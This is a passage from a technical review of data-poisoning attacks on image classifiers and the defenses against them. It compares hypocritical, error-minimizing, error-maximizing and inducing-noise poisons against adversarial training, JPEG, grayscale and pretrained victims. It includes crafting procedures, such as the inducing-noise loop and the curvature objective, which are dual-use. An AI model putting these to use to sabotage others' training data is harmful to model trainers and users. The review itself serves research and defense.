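| Defense budget | Clean data | PIL poison | Loss due to the poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 88.31 | 78.15 | 10.16 |
| 4/255 | 86.41 | 83.36 | 3.05 |
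| 8/255 | 80.59 | 79.25 | 1.34 |
| 16/255 | 60.15 | 58.23 | 1.92 |

Adversarial training with the full budget of 8/255 nearly eliminates the poison's effect, but 4/255 gives the best accuracy because the training itself lowers accuracy less. At 2/255, the poison still lowers accuracy by ten points. A budget that small may work much less well against other poisons. *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* (2026) reports that at 2/255, even poisons not designed to resist adversarial training prevented networks from learning properly.

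Adversarial training with half the poison's budget is risky if the trainer does not know which poison to expect. In 2024, Styborski, Lyu and colleagues used a defense budget of 4/255 against poisons of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 (*Exploiting Supervised Poison Vulnerability to Strengthen Self-Supervised Defense*). Clean accuracy was 89.57% without poison, 89.31% with error-minimizing noise and 85.67% with error-maximizing perturbations. It was 34.45% with robust error-minimizing noise, which Fu and colleagues designed to survive adversarial training with a smaller budget than the poison's.

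The same defense seemed to recover much less accuracy on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, where it reached 69.76% on clean data but about 43% on both the error-minimizing and the error-maximizing poison. Part of this gap must come from the amount of data, because Styborski and colleagues made those two poisoned sets from only a fifth of the images to save crafting time. Accuracy was 57.34% with robust error-minimizing noise, for which they did not reduce the number of images. The defense therefore seems to recover less accuracy on larger images, but the 43% figure overstates the shortfall.

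### A poison that raises the Bayes error

A poison from November 2025 took a different approach. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimization*, tried to make the classes themselves harder to tell apart. The Bayes error of a data distribution is the lowest error rate that any classifier could achieve on it:

the average over x of [ 1 − max over c of p(y = c | x) ]

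Nobody knows these probabilities for real images, so Zhang and colleagues estimate them from neighbors. The estimate for each image is a weighted average of the other images' labels, with more weight on images that have similar ResNet-18 features. The algorithm then changes all the images by gradient ascent, within a budget of 8/255, to make the estimated probabilities less concentrated on one label. On CIFAR-10 this raised the estimated Bayes error from 0.0565 to 0.2453.

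A ResNet-18 trained normally on the poisoned data reached 28.12% clean accuracy, and adversarial training raised this to 74.5%. Zhang and colleagues put this 21.5% below training on the original images and call the resulting model largely unusable. But they are evidently comparing it with normal training on clean data, which reached about 95%. Adversarial training on clean data reaches 81% to 85% in the other experiments with a defense budget of 8/255. If Zhang and colleagues used a similar budget, the poison accounts for only about 6 to 11 of the missing points.

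That is still more than most of the 2021 poisons achieved, and it doesn't contradict the theorem. By moving images of different classes closer together, the poison can raise the worst-case loss around them, which weakens the bound on the clean loss. "Provably" in the title refers to the estimated Bayes error of the poisoned images, which the algorithm cannot lower if its steps are small enough. This does not guarantee that a victim model will do badly on clean images.

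## Adversarial training loses robustness on hypocritical data

Adversarial training on hypocritical data yields higher clean accuracy but lower robustness. In the 2022 CIFAR-10 experiments by Tao and colleagues, accuracy under their strongest attack fell from 46.99% to 35.44%, a relative drop of about a quarter.

### The goal of a stability attack

A stability attack aims to lower the victim model's robust accuracy. Tao and colleagues write the problem as

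maximize over p the average over clean images (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ\*(p), x + δ, y) ]

where θ\*(p) stands for the weights that the victim learns from the images xᵢ + pᵢ, and ‖pᵢ‖ ≤ ε for every i. A test-time attacker chooses δ once the victim has finished training.

A stability attack matters only to someone who trains adversarially, because normally trained models lack robustness even without poisoning. All those that Tao and colleagues tested, including one trained on clean data, had 0% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack.

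The exact problem is even harder to solve than the one for availability attacks because it contains another maximization. Tao and colleagues again take a shortcut and use hypocritical perturbations, which the Gaussian model suggests should work.

### Why the brittle classifier comes back

In that model, the strong feature has a clean mean of 1, and each of the d weak features has a clean mean of η. This time the poisoner shifts every feature by ε, including the strong one. The hypocritical poison raises the means to 1 + ε and η + ε, and the error-maximizing poison lowers them to 1 − ε and η − ε.

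The earlier calculation for a defense budget of 2η works for any budget b. If feature i has a mean of mᵢ and a weight of wᵢ, its average contribution to the correct class after the worst permitted change is

wᵢmᵢ − b|wᵢ|

For a positive weight, this equals wᵢ(mᵢ − b), the contribution of a feature with mean mᵢ − b under no attack. For linear classifiers, adversarial training is therefore equivalent to normal training on data with each feature mean moved toward zero by b, or set to zero if it was already within b of zero.

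With b = ε, the means become:

| Training data | Means in the data | Means after shrinking by ε |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 and η | 1 − ε and 0 |
| Error-maximizing | 1 − ε and η − ε | 1 − 2ε and 0 |
| Hypocritical | 1 + ε and η + ε | 1 and η |

On error-maximizing data, adversarial training produces a classifier that uses only the strong feature if η/2 ≤ ε < 1/2. On hypocritical data, the shrinking exactly cancels the poison, so adversarial training produces the same brittle classifier as normal training on clean data.

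For example, let σ = 1/3, η = 0.01, ε = 0.02 and d = 30,000, and suppose a test-time attacker moves every feature of a clean input by 0.02 against the correct class.

- The robust classifier uses only the strong feature, whose mean drops to 0.98. Its accuracy is Φ(0.98 / (1/3)) = Φ(2.94), or 99.8%.
- The brittle classifier also gives each weak feature a weight of 0.01. The attack turns their mean from 0.01 to −0.01, so together they contribute 30,000 × 0.01 × (−0.01) = −3. The average score is 0.98 − 3 = −2.02, with a standard deviation of 0.667. Its accuracy is Φ(−3.03), or about 0.1%.

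Without an attack, the brittle classifier makes about one mistake in a billion predictions, while the robust one makes about one in 740.

### How large the defense budget must be

The trainer can remove the weak features by shrinking the means further. On hypocritical data their mean is ε + η, so a defense budget of ε + η reduces it to zero. Tao and colleagues prove that any smaller budget leaves some weight on all the weak features. In the example, robust accuracy rises steeply just before the budget reaches this value:

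| Defense budget | Weak-feature mean after shrinking | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| 0.025 | 0.005 | 12 |
| 0.0275 | 0.0025 | 73 |
| 0.03 | 0 | 99.8 |

For real images nobody knows η, but a budget of 2ε is enough for any data and any poison of size ε. The proof extends the one for clean accuracy, in which the inner search can use a budget of ε to undo the poison. With 2ε, the search can undo the poison and still have ε left to attack the original image. For any δ no larger than ε, the change δ − p has a size of at most 2ε and turns the poisoned image x + p into x + δ. Therefore

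max over ‖ξ‖ ≤ 2ε of L(θ, x + p + ξ, y) ≥ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y)

If the trainer achieves a low worst-case loss within 2ε of the poisoned images, the worst-case loss within ε of the originals must be low too.

With an attack budget of 8/255, the trainer would need a defense budget of 16/255, and it is difficult to train a robust model at that budget. In *Assessing Vulnerabilities of Adversarial Learning Algorithm through Poisoning Attacks*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2023) trained a ResNet-18 at that budget on clean CIFAR-10 images. The model correctly classified only 32.68% of test images under attacks of the same size, so a bound based on such a model would guarantee little.

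### A slightly robust crafting model

For the stability attack, Tao and colleagues adversarially trained the crafting model for 10 epochs with a budget of 2/255, a quarter of the attack budget. They got the idea from the Gaussian model, where even the brittle classifier withstands perturbations smaller than η, because these shrink the weak features without reversing them.

In their tests, this choice greatly strengthened the poison. Of the crafting budgets they tried, 2/255 lowered the victim's robustness the most. The number of adversarial training passes mattered less, and anything from 10 to 80 worked well.

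It makes sense that an intermediate budget would be best. A normally trained crafting model may rely on patterns so fragile that the victim's inner search removes them even after the poisoner strengthens them. A very robust crafting model would mostly strengthen features that are hard to attack, which would not make the victim more fragile. This explanation goes beyond the Gaussian model, in which all weak features are equally fragile.

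### Measured losses of robustness

In the main experiments, the poisoner, the trainer and the test-time attacker each had a budget of 8/255, and the victim was a ResNet-18. The table gives the average percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 over three runs. PGD-20 is a 20-step PGD attack. AutoAttack combines several attacks, and Tao and colleagues consider it the most reliable test.

| Poison | Clean accuracy | PGD-20 | AutoAttack |
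|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.17 | 50.63 | 46.99 |
| Error-minimizing | 83.67 | 50.74 | 47.25 |
| Neural tangent attack | 82.99 | 49.17 | 45.36 |
| DeepConfuse | 81.25 | 48.25 | 44.79 |
| Error-maximizing | 77.35 | 49.95 | 46.13 |
| Hypocritical | 88.07 | 37.61 | 35.44 |

The hypocritical poison lowered AutoAttack accuracy by 11.6 percentage points, with a standard deviation between runs of less than one point. No other poison lowered it by more than 2.2 points. This almost reverses the ranking from normal training, where the hypocritical poison did the least damage and the error-maximizing poison did the most.

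The comparison favors the hypocritical poison somewhat, because Tao and colleagues designed only that one to work against adversarial training. On three other datasets they made both kinds of perturbation with the same slightly robust crafting model, which is a fairer test. The table gives AutoAttack accuracy in percent:

| Dataset | Clean data | Error-maximizing | Hypocritical |
|---|---|---|---|
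| SVHN | 50.50 | 42.48 | 35.43 |
| CIFAR-100 | 24.30 | 22.71 | 18.74 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 18.54 | 16.83 | 12.53 |

The hypocritical poison again did more harm, removing between 23% and 32% of the original robust accuracy. But the error-maximizing poison is not as harmless as the Gaussian model implies. On SVHN, it lowered robust accuracy by eight points and clean accuracy by more than six, which suggests that the victim had become a worse classifier in general.

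The stability attack transfers almost perfectly to other networks. Tao and colleagues trained five other architectures on the ResNet-18 poison, from the small MobileNetV2 to the larger WideResNet-28-10. PGD-20 accuracy fell by 12 to 14 points on each, compared with 13 on ResNet-18. In Liu and colleagues' experiments with normal training, by contrast, the hypocritical poison was clearly weaker on other convolutional networks.

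Tao and colleagues also tested whether the poison made adversarially trained victims rely more on non-robust features. Following an experiment by Ilyas and colleagues, they used each victim to perturb images toward random wrong classes, relabeled the images with those classes, and trained a new classifier on them. The new classifier reached 56.77% accuracy on ordinary test images when the perturbations came from the poisoned victim, but only 27.46% when they came from a victim trained on clean data. The poisoned victim had evidently learned far more predictive non-robust features, as expected from the theory.

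### The same effect from robust error-minimizing noise

Robust error-minimizing noise is also crafted with an adversarially trained model, so Tao and colleagues suspected that it could serve as a stability attack. With both budgets at 8/255, the noise lowered AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 33.09%.

For a fair comparison, Tao and colleagues averaged the hypocritical poison's gradients over random image transformations, as Fu and colleagues do for robust error-minimizing noise. This lowered AutoAttack accuracy from 35.44% to 32.79%, which is 0.3 points lower than with Fu and colleagues' noise. The difference is smaller than the standard deviation of Tao and colleagues' own result, although they conclude that their poison is reliably more effective. Robust error-minimizing noise was slightly more harmful under two of the other four attacks. The two poisons are about equally strong, and the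 hypocritical one's main advantage is that it takes far less time to make.

Zhang and colleagues independently tested robust error-minimizing noise with both budgets at 8/255. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy fell from 50.47% to 37.92% while clean accuracy rose from 81.45% to 83.68%, the same pattern as with hypocritical data. They recorded the best accuracy reached during training, because robustness can collapse late in training on poisoned data and a careful trainer would stop before then. Most of the damage on CIFAR-10 therefore does not come from training too long. On CIFAR-100, robust accuracy fell only from 27.95% to 26.55%.

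### Training with a larger budget

The theory suggests that the trainer should respond with a larger defense budget, and on CIFAR-10 this works. Tao and colleagues tried it with ordinary adversarial training and two variants. TRADES separately penalizes predictions that change under attack, and MART gives extra weight to images that the model gets wrong. The table gives accuracy in percent after training on hypocritical data, using the best defense budget for each method:

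| Method | Defense budget | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 8/255 | 88.07 | 35.44 |
| Adversarial training | 14/255 | 80.00 | 48.63 |
| TRADES | 12/255 | 79.63 | 47.83 |
| MART | 14/255 | 77.29 | 47.67 |

Adding data augmentation at the original budget helped much less. The best of four methods, Gaussian smoothing, reached 40.07% under AutoAttack.

The 48.63% is even higher than the 46.99% that clean data gives at 8/255. But both the data and the budget differ between these figures, and Tao and colleagues do not report how clean data fares at 14/255. The nearest measurements come from Wang, Wang and Wang (2021), in *Fooling Adversarial Training with Inducing Noise*. They trained a ResNet-18 on clean CIFAR-10 images with several defense budgets and always tested it with PGD-20 at 8/255:

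| Defense budget | Clean accuracy (%) | PGD-20 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 92.62 | 29.26 |
| 4/255 | 90.17 | 41.05 |
| 8/255 | 85.14 | 51.71 |
| 16/255 | 67.94 | 52.54 |

With clean training data, doubling the budget from 8/255 to 16/255 adds less than one point of robustness and lowers clean accuracy by 17 points. Linear interpolation between those two rows gives roughly 72% clean accuracy at 14/255, while the results of Zhang and colleagues at 12/255 and 16/255 suggest about 67%. Training on hypocritical data at 14/255 gives 80.00% clean accuracy and 52.92% PGD-20 accuracy. The poisoned data thus seems to produce a better classifier at 14/255 than clean data would.

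In the Gaussian model, adversarial training loses robustness because the poison strengthens every feature by ε before the defense shrinks it by b, which leaves the same means as shrinking clean data by b − ε. The poison cancels part of the defense, and only the rest makes the classifier robust. In the model, a poison of 8/255 completely cancels a defense of 8/255.

Real poisons cancel less of the defense's budget, roughly 4.6/255. Adversarial training at 8/255 on hypocritical data gives a PGD-20 accuracy of 37.61%, which training on clean data would reach at about 3.4/255, interpolating from the table. If the poison cancels the same amount at 14/255, the defense would act like one of about 9.4/255 on clean data, giving around 82% clean accuracy and 52% under PGD-20, close to the measured values. This is a rough calculation that combines two groups' experiments, but it fits both budgets tested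 on hypocritical data.

A trainer who knows about the poison can therefore restore robustness while losing about two points of clean accuracy compared with ordinary adversarial training on clean data. A trainer who uses a budget of 14/255 as a precaution on data that turns out to be clean would lose more than ten points. Tao and colleagues add that finding the right budget is slow because each attempt requires another full run of adversarial training.

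### Poisoned validation images hide the problem

The search also requires a trustworthy way to measure robustness, because testing the model on images held out from the poisoned dataset can give misleading results. Wang, Liu and Gao (2024), in *Data-Dependent Stability Analysis of Adversarial Training*, studied the robust generalization gap, which is how much worse a model performs under attack on new data than on its training data. "Stability" in their title refers to how little a trained model changes when someone replaces one training example, and is unrelated to stability attacks.

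They derived an upper limit on the gap that depends on the distribution of the data, so poisoning the data can change it. To test this, they added poisons of 8/255 to both the training and the test images of CIFAR-10 and trained with a defense budget of 4/255. Hypocritical perturbations, error-minimizing noise and its robust version all narrowed the gap on poisoned data, even though they lowered robust test accuracy. On CIFAR-100, stronger hypocritical perturbations led to a narrower gap and lower robust test accuracy.

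If a trainer has only poisoned images, the model would seem to generalize unusually well. The mathematical result covers only the gap on poisoned data, so it does not prove that robustness on clean images must fall.

### Mixing clean and poisoned images

The attack weakens quickly when the poisoner does not control the whole training set. Tao and colleagues replaced some of the poisoned CIFAR-10 images with clean ones and compared the result with training on the clean ones alone. The table gives PGD-20 accuracy in percent after adversarial training at 8/255:

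| Share of clean images | Clean images alone | With error-maximizing images | With hypocritical images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30.65 | 48.33 | 41.51 |
| 20% | 37.99 | 48.23 | 43.66 |
| 40% | 44.95 | 49.68 | 46.98 |
| 60% | 47.17 | 50.15 | 49.20 |
| 80% | 49.78 | 51.21 | 50.56 |

Tao and colleagues adopt Fowl and colleagues' criterion that an attack is effective if adding the poisoned images does not significantly improve on training on the clean subset alone. By this standard, the hypocritical poison fails when clean images are scarce. When 10% of the images are clean, adding the poisoned ones raises robust accuracy by almost 11 points and clean accuracy from 63.90% to 87.49%. The gain in robust accuracy shrinks to two points when 40% or 60% of the images are clean, and to 0.8 points at 80%, which could be chance.

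Tao and colleagues instead emphasize that models trained on the mixtures are often less robust than a model trained on a fully clean dataset, which reaches 50.63%. This is the right comparison for sabotage, where the poisoner wants to spoil data that would otherwise have been good. Poisoning 90% of the images lowers robustness by nine points, but poisoning 40% lowers it by less than two. The clean subset alone is the right comparison for someone who wants to make their images useless to a scraper, and compared with that baseline, the poisoned images are still valuable.

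### Inducing noise and larger attack budgets

A poisoner with a larger budget can do much more damage. Wang and colleagues developed inducing noise, which works like an error-maximizing poison but uses a crafting model that learns along with the noise:

1. Start with an untrained network and random noise on each image.
2. Run 60 PGD steps on each image to make the network assign it to the next class in a fixed cycle.
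3. Adversarially train the network for 30 weight updates on the noisy images, labeled with those wrong classes.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the network assigns 99% of the noisy images to the intended wrong class, then release them with their correct labels.

The loop usually ends before the network has completed one pass through the data.

With an attack budget of 32/255 and a defense budget of 8/255, the victim model's PGD-20 accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 51.71% to 0.57%, and its clean accuracy fell from 85.14% to 56.52%. The model still classified more than 95% of its poisoned training images correctly under attack, so its training results would look excellent.

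Wang and colleagues found that, for the attack to work, the crafting model must be robust and every image of a class must move toward the same wrong class. Perturbations from a normally trained model had almost no effect even at 32/255, while perturbations from an adversarially trained model lowered robust accuracy to about 30%. Choosing the wrong class at random for each image also failed. Training the crafting model together with the perturbations reduced robust accuracy from 31.4% to 0.6%.

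The larger budget matters too, as the shrinking rule from the Gaussian model shows. An error-maximizing poison of size a changes a feature's mean from m to m − a, and adversarial training then moves it toward zero by b. The feature ends up pointing to the wrong class if m is smaller than a − b. When the two budgets are equal, this cannot happen to any feature that was originally useful. With a poison budget of 32/255 and a training budget of 8/255, it can happen to features with means of up to 24/255, including some strong enough to withstand ordinary attacks. Hypocritical perturbations don't need a larger budget than adversarial training, since they only have to offset the shrinking.

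The larger budget also makes other poisons more harmful. Error-minimizing noise hardly affects robustness when both budgets are 8/255, but in Wang and colleagues' tests at 32/255 it reduced PGD-20 accuracy to 13.34%. However, a change of 32/255 is an eighth of the full color range and much harder to hide than one of 8/255.

A larger defense budget or some clean data weakens inducing noise, as it does the hypocritical poison. When the trainer doubled the defense budget to 16/255, PGD-20 accuracy recovered to 44.25%, compared with 52.54% when training on clean data. Replacing a fifth of the poisoned images with clean ones raised PGD-20 accuracy from 0.57% to 37.92%, slightly more than the 35.15% from training on those clean images alone.

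Zhang and colleagues avoided the usual perturbation budget by placing a small visible sticker on each image. The sticker covers about 3% of the picture, and its pixels can take any value. A trainer with a defense budget of 8/255 got 38.39% robust accuracy and 63.69% clean accuracy, down from 50.47% and 81.45%. In their tests, the sticker reduced robustness about as much as robust error-minimizing noise did. The drop in clean accuracy would make a trainer more likely to notice that something was wrong.

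*A Comprehensive Analysis of the Current Status of Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks* (2026) reports newer tests of several poisons. Robust error-minimizing noise and the one-pixel shortcut again withstood adversarial training better than the others.

### Deferred Poisoning

He, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Deferred Poisoning*, tried to produce a similar hidden weakness in normally trained models. Such models already fail under attacks of 8/255, so the aim was to make them fail under much smaller changes, including natural noise. The method increases the curvature of the loss (how sharply its slope changes as the image changes), so that even a small change to an image can raise the loss a lot.

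The procedure alternates between training a crafting model on both clean and poisoned images and updating the perturbations p to minimize

L(θ, x + p, y) − ‖Hv‖²

Here H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the pixels, and v is a unit vector. The first term is the error-minimizing objective, and the second rewards high curvature. Computing H in full takes about eight seconds per CIFAR-10 image, but computing only Hv takes about 0.008 seconds. Poisoning all of CIFAR-10 still takes about four hours.

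With an attack budget of only 3/255, a ResNet-18 trained on poisoned Tiny-ImageNet data kept its clean accuracy of 72%, but the smallest change needed to fool it fell from an average of 0.28% of the image's size to 0.09%. The poison was easier to notice on CIFAR-10, where a VGG-16's clean accuracy fell from 89% to 75%. When He and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the test images, the poisoned VGG-16 got 45% right, compared with 80% for one trained on clean data.

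Adversarial training did little to help that network. Under a single-step attack, the smallest successful change rose only from 0.58% to 0.71% of the image's size, compared with 1.86% for a VGG-16 trained normally on clean data. He and colleagues reached 1.72% with a training method that directly lowers the curvature of the loss around each image.

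## Image compression, clean data and pretrained victims

A trainer can also undo much of a poison's damage by compressing the images before training. On CIFAR-10, converting hypocritically perturbed images to low-quality JPEGs raises clean accuracy from about 70% to 85%. That matches adversarial training and takes about a seventh of the time. The best kind of compression depends on how the poisoner made the noise.

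### Fine noise and patches of color

Liu and colleagues compared 12 poisons in 2023 and noticed that the noise's appearance depends on how long the crafting model has trained. Hypocritical and error-maximizing perturbations, which come from fully trained models, have a high spatial frequency, meaning they change quickly from one pixel to the next. Error-minimizing noise, which comes from a barely trained model, changes slowly across the image but differs strongly between the red, green and blue values, so it looks like soft patches of color.

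Liu and colleagues attribute this to networks' tendency to fit coarse patterns before fine ones, since a perturbation computed from a model's gradients can only exploit patterns to which the model already responds. To test this, they computed perturbations that lowered the loss and others that raised it, using a network trained for 1, 2, 3, 30 and 60 passes through the data. Both kinds of noise became finer with more training, so the length of training seems to affect the noise's frequency more than whether the poisoner lowers or raises the loss. However, they judged this from pictures of the noise and did not measure its frequencies.

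They also trained a network on hypocritical data and tested it on images carrying different poisons. It classified 99.98% of test images correctly with hypocritical perturbations, but only 1.59% with error-maximizing ones. With error-minimizing noise it scored 71.55%, about the same as on clean images. The network evidently relied on features that error-maximizing perturbations reverse and error-minimizing noise barely changes.

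### A different treatment for each poison

JPEG compression divides an image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, represents each block as a sum of wave patterns, and rounds the strength of each pattern. It rounds the finest patterns most heavily, so it should remove hypocritical and error-maximizing noise.

Grayscale conversion replaces a pixel's three color values with one weighted average, about 0.30 of the red, 0.59 of the green and 0.11 of the blue. If a perturbation raises red by 8 steps and lowers blue by 8, the gray value rises by only about 1.5 steps. Grayscale should therefore remove the color patches of error-minimizing noise but leave fine changes in brightness.

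The benchmark by Qin and colleagues supports these predictions. The table gives the clean accuracy of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 in percent:

| Treatment | Hypocritical | Error-minimizing | Error-maximizing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.38 | 20.78 | 6.27 |
| JPEG | 85.21 | 80.72 | 84.08 |
| Grayscale | 63.35 | 92.03 | 11.01 |
| Adversarial augmentation | 88.44 | 93.61 | 79.05 |
| Diffusion cleaning | 85.94 | 75.62 | 87.75 |

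Converting images to grayscale almost completely removes error-minimizing noise but does little or nothing against the other two poisons. The JPEG results are weaker evidence for the frequency explanation, because JPEG also restores most of the accuracy lost to error-minimizing noise. One likely reason is that JPEG usually stores color more coarsely than brightness.

Liu and colleagues got similar results for the hypocritical poison. Accuracy was 71.54% without treatment, 85.45% with JPEG compression and 61.86% with grayscale. Training on clean images with the same JPEG compression gave 85.38%, so JPEG removed the poison's entire effect, and the remaining loss of accuracy came from the compression itself.

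In both experiments, grayscale made the hypocritical poison more harmful. This was partly because Liu and colleagues trained on gray images and tested on color ones. When they converted the test images to gray too, accuracy rose to 75.20%, slightly higher than without treatment. The mismatch hardly matters for a network trained on clean gray images, which scored 92.41% on color test images and 92.62% on gray ones.

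### How strongly to compress

Those JPEG results from Liu and colleagues used a quality setting of 10 out of 100, which visibly degrades a picture. They also tried milder compression:

| JPEG quality | Clean data | Hypocritical | Error-minimizing | Error-maximizing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 85.38 | 85.45 | 81.50 | 83.87 |
| 30 | 89.49 | 89.14 | 70.48 | 84.82 |
| 50 | 90.80 | 90.16 | 54.22 | 77.98 |
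| 70 | 91.85 | 88.10 | 42.23 | 57.45 |
| 90 | 93.06 | 70.66 | 21.98 | 11.97 |

They conclude that milder settings work worse, which is true for error-minimizing noise. The best setting for the hypocritical poison, however, is quality 50, where accuracy is less than one point below that of equally compressed clean data. This table also supports the frequency explanation better than the results at quality 10 do. Moderate compression removes most of the fine noise and leaves much of the color pattern.

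A trainer who does not know which poison to expect can combine grayscale with JPEG at quality 10. This combination gave 81.9% to 83.1% on all three poisons and 83.8% on clean data.

JPEG compression counters the hypocritical poison even at a larger perturbation budget. At 16/255, the poison left only 58.3% clean accuracy, but compressing the training images raised it to 85.07%. JPEG also works when the poison covers a single class. After training on perturbed automobiles, a network recognized only 4.00% of clean ones, but this rose to 94.90% when Liu and colleagues compressed the training images. A person who perturbs only their own photos would therefore gain little if the scraper compresses them.

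Compression works less well in some settings. With a vision transformer as the victim, JPEG compression lowered accuracy on hypocritical data from 67.49% to 55.17%. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, it raised accuracy on error-maximizing data from 24.64% to 44.74%, still well below the 58.20% reached with compressed clean images. Liu and colleagues did not test the hypocritical poison on ImageNet.

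A poisoner who expects the images to be compressed can account for that when crafting the poison. Liu and colleagues did this for error-minimizing noise by passing the images through simulated grayscale and JPEG steps before computing the gradient. At 8/255, the adapted noise was a poor compromise. Accuracy was still 69.48% after JPEG, and without any treatment it was 48.93%, more than twice the accuracy with ordinary error-minimizing noise. At 16/255, the adapted noise was much stronger, and accuracy after JPEG was only 28.94%. They did not adapt the hypocritical poison, although its algorithm would allow the same change.

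Error-minimizing noise can also be finer than color patches. Wang, Zhu and Gao (2024), in *Efficient Availability Attacks against Supervised and Contrastive Learning Simultaneously*, crafted such noise while randomly cropping the images, shifting their colors and turning some of them gray. Grayscale no longer helped against this noise, with accuracy at 18.9% without treatment and 18.2% in grayscale. JPEG compression still restored accuracy to 84.9%. The noise therefore depends on the augmentation used in crafting as well as on the crafting model's stage of training.

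### Stronger augmentation and diffusion cleaning

Ordinary augmentation barely affects the hypocritical poison. Qin and colleagues tried erasing parts of images, pasting parts of one image into another and blending pairs of images. Accuracy stayed between 67% and 74%.

Adversarial augmentation is much more effective. For each training image, it generates several randomly altered versions and trains on the one with the highest loss. This resembles adversarial training, but it searches over image transformations instead of small pixel changes. It was the best defense against the hypocritical poison in the benchmark, at 88.44%, but it requires more computation than compression.

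Diffusion cleaning adds random noise to each poisoned image, then restores the image with a model trained to turn noisy images into clean ones. This should remove the poison along with the added noise. The method worked best against error-maximizing perturbations and worst against error-minimizing noise, while adversarial augmentation showed the reverse. Random pixel noise probably hides fine patterns more easily than broad patches of color. The method also needs a suitable diffusion model, trained beforehand on other images.

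Self-supervised training can also weaken a poison. Contrastive learning, one form of it, trains a network to produce similar features for two randomly altered copies of the same image. Wang and colleagues trained a network this way on poisoned CIFAR-10 images, then fitted a linear classifier to its features using the same poisoned images with their labels. Clean accuracy was 86.9% on hypocritical data and 89.0% on error-minimizing data, compared with 91.3% on clean data. Targeted error-maximizing perturbations remained largely effective, lowering accuracy to 48.4%.

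### Adding clean images

In 2021 Tao and colleagues suggested adding clean images to the poisoned ones. They tested this on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers with about 73,000 ordinary training images and 531,000 extra ones. Normally trained models became more accurate as more of the extra clean images were added. Adversarially trained models improved too, and Tao and colleagues recommend combining adversarial training with added clean images.

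Liu and colleagues instead kept the size of CIFAR-10 fixed and poisoned only part of it. The table gives clean accuracy in percent after normal training:

| Share of clean images | Hypocritical | Error-minimizing | Error-maximizing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 71.54 | 21.05 | 8.17 |
| 10% | 89.35 | 79.57 | 85.98 |
| 20% | 90.64 | 86.63 | 88.42 |
| 40% | 92.56 | 91.07 | 91.27 |
| 60% | 93.34 | 92.62 | 92.75 |

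Even less clean data can restore much of the accuracy. Wang and colleagues tested their own versions of the error-minimizing and targeted error-maximizing poisons, crafted with the stronger augmentation. When 5% of the images were clean, accuracy rose from 18.9% to 75.6% with the error-minimizing poison and from 9.2% to 82.1% with the targeted error-maximizing one. They did not test hypocritical perturbations.

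The Gaussian model from the earlier sections greatly underestimates this recovery. When t = 1 and σ = 1, the error-maximizing poison leaves 50% accuracy. If a tenth of the inputs are clean, the average of each weak feature moves only from −η to −0.8η, and a linear classifier that weights each feature by its average would reach about 56%. Deep networks are more flexible and can use the planted pattern where it is present while still learning from the picture where it is absent, which they must do to fit the clean images.

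Neither experiment compares the mixtures with training on the clean images alone, which is needed to judge protection. Liu and colleagues' mixture with 10% clean images contained 5,000 clean photographs. A model trained from scratch on these alone would probably not reach 89% accuracy, so the hypocritically perturbed images very likely helped.

Clean data also affects whether compression helps. When 10% of the images were clean, JPEG at quality 10 lowered accuracy on the hypocritical mixture from 89.35% to 85.10%, but still raised it on the error-minimizing mixture from 79.57% to 84.40%.

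### Victims that start from pretrained weights

All the victim networks described so far started from random weights. Two papers from 2026 tested how poisons affect fine-tuning, in which the trainer takes a pretrained network (one already trained on a large dataset such as ImageNet) and continues training it on the poisoned images.

In March, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Priors Backfire*, fine-tuned all the weights of ImageNet-pretrained networks on poisoned data. The table gives the clean accuracy of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 in percent:

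| Training data | From random weights | From ImageNet weights |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | – | 84.10 |
| Error-minimizing | 16.42 | 61.82 |
| Robust error-minimizing | 15.18 | 74.46 |
| Separable noise | 13.54 | 54.20 |

Pretraining recovered much of the accuracy but seldom all of it. One poison, made by a generator network, still held accuracy down to 23.17%. The pretrained victims reached 84.10% on clean data, well below the roughly 95% that a ResNet-18 usually reaches from scratch, so they were not especially good classifiers even without poisoning.

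To check that the pretrained weights caused the recovery, Li and colleagues replaced the network's pretrained layers with random ones step by step, and accuracy on the poisoned data fell as they did so. The source of the weights also matters. Against error-minimizing noise on CIFAR-10, weights trained on CIFAR-100, another set of small photographs, gave 48.58% accuracy, while weights trained on house numbers gave 28.33%.

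*Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations*, from May, covers trainers who freeze some of the pretrained layers. With the first two of a ResNet-18's four blocks frozen, accuracy was 64.93% on error-minimizing data and 90.54% on clean data. With the last two frozen instead, accuracy on error-minimizing data was 43.15%. The early layers therefore seem to provide most of the protection against the poison.

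The paper attributes this to early layers trained on natural photographs, which respond mainly to coarse structure and pass on little of the noise. It describes even error-minimizing noise as mid-to-high frequency, whereas Liu and colleagues found such noise to be low-frequency. Both can be right because the May paper measures the noise relative to natural images, whose energy is concentrated at low frequencies. By that standard, noise can look high-frequency even if it varies more slowly across an image than other poisons do.

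### What this means for hypocritical perturbations

Neither 2026 paper tested hypocritical or error-maximizing perturbations on pretrained victims. The filtering explanation suggests that both would be less effective on them, since their noise is even finer than error-minimizing noise. But a fully trained network produced this noise, and adversarial examples show that such networks can be very sensitive to fine patterns, so the error-minimizing results are not enough to predict how well these perturbations would work.

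Both papers tried crafting models with pretrained weights, but "pretrained" means something different there. The crafting model starts from weights learned on another dataset and keeps training along with the noise, rather than being trained on the clean images and then frozen.

This change helped error-minimizing noise only slightly on CIFAR-10, where Li and colleagues found that it lowered accuracy from 61.82% to 59.84%. It helped the robust version more, lowering accuracy from 74.46% to 56.08%. A poisoner seldom knows which pretrained weights a scraper will download, and the noise is less effective on weights it wasn't made for. In the May paper's tests, noise made for one set of ImageNet weights left 28% accuracy on a victim with those weights, but at least 45% on victims with other weights.

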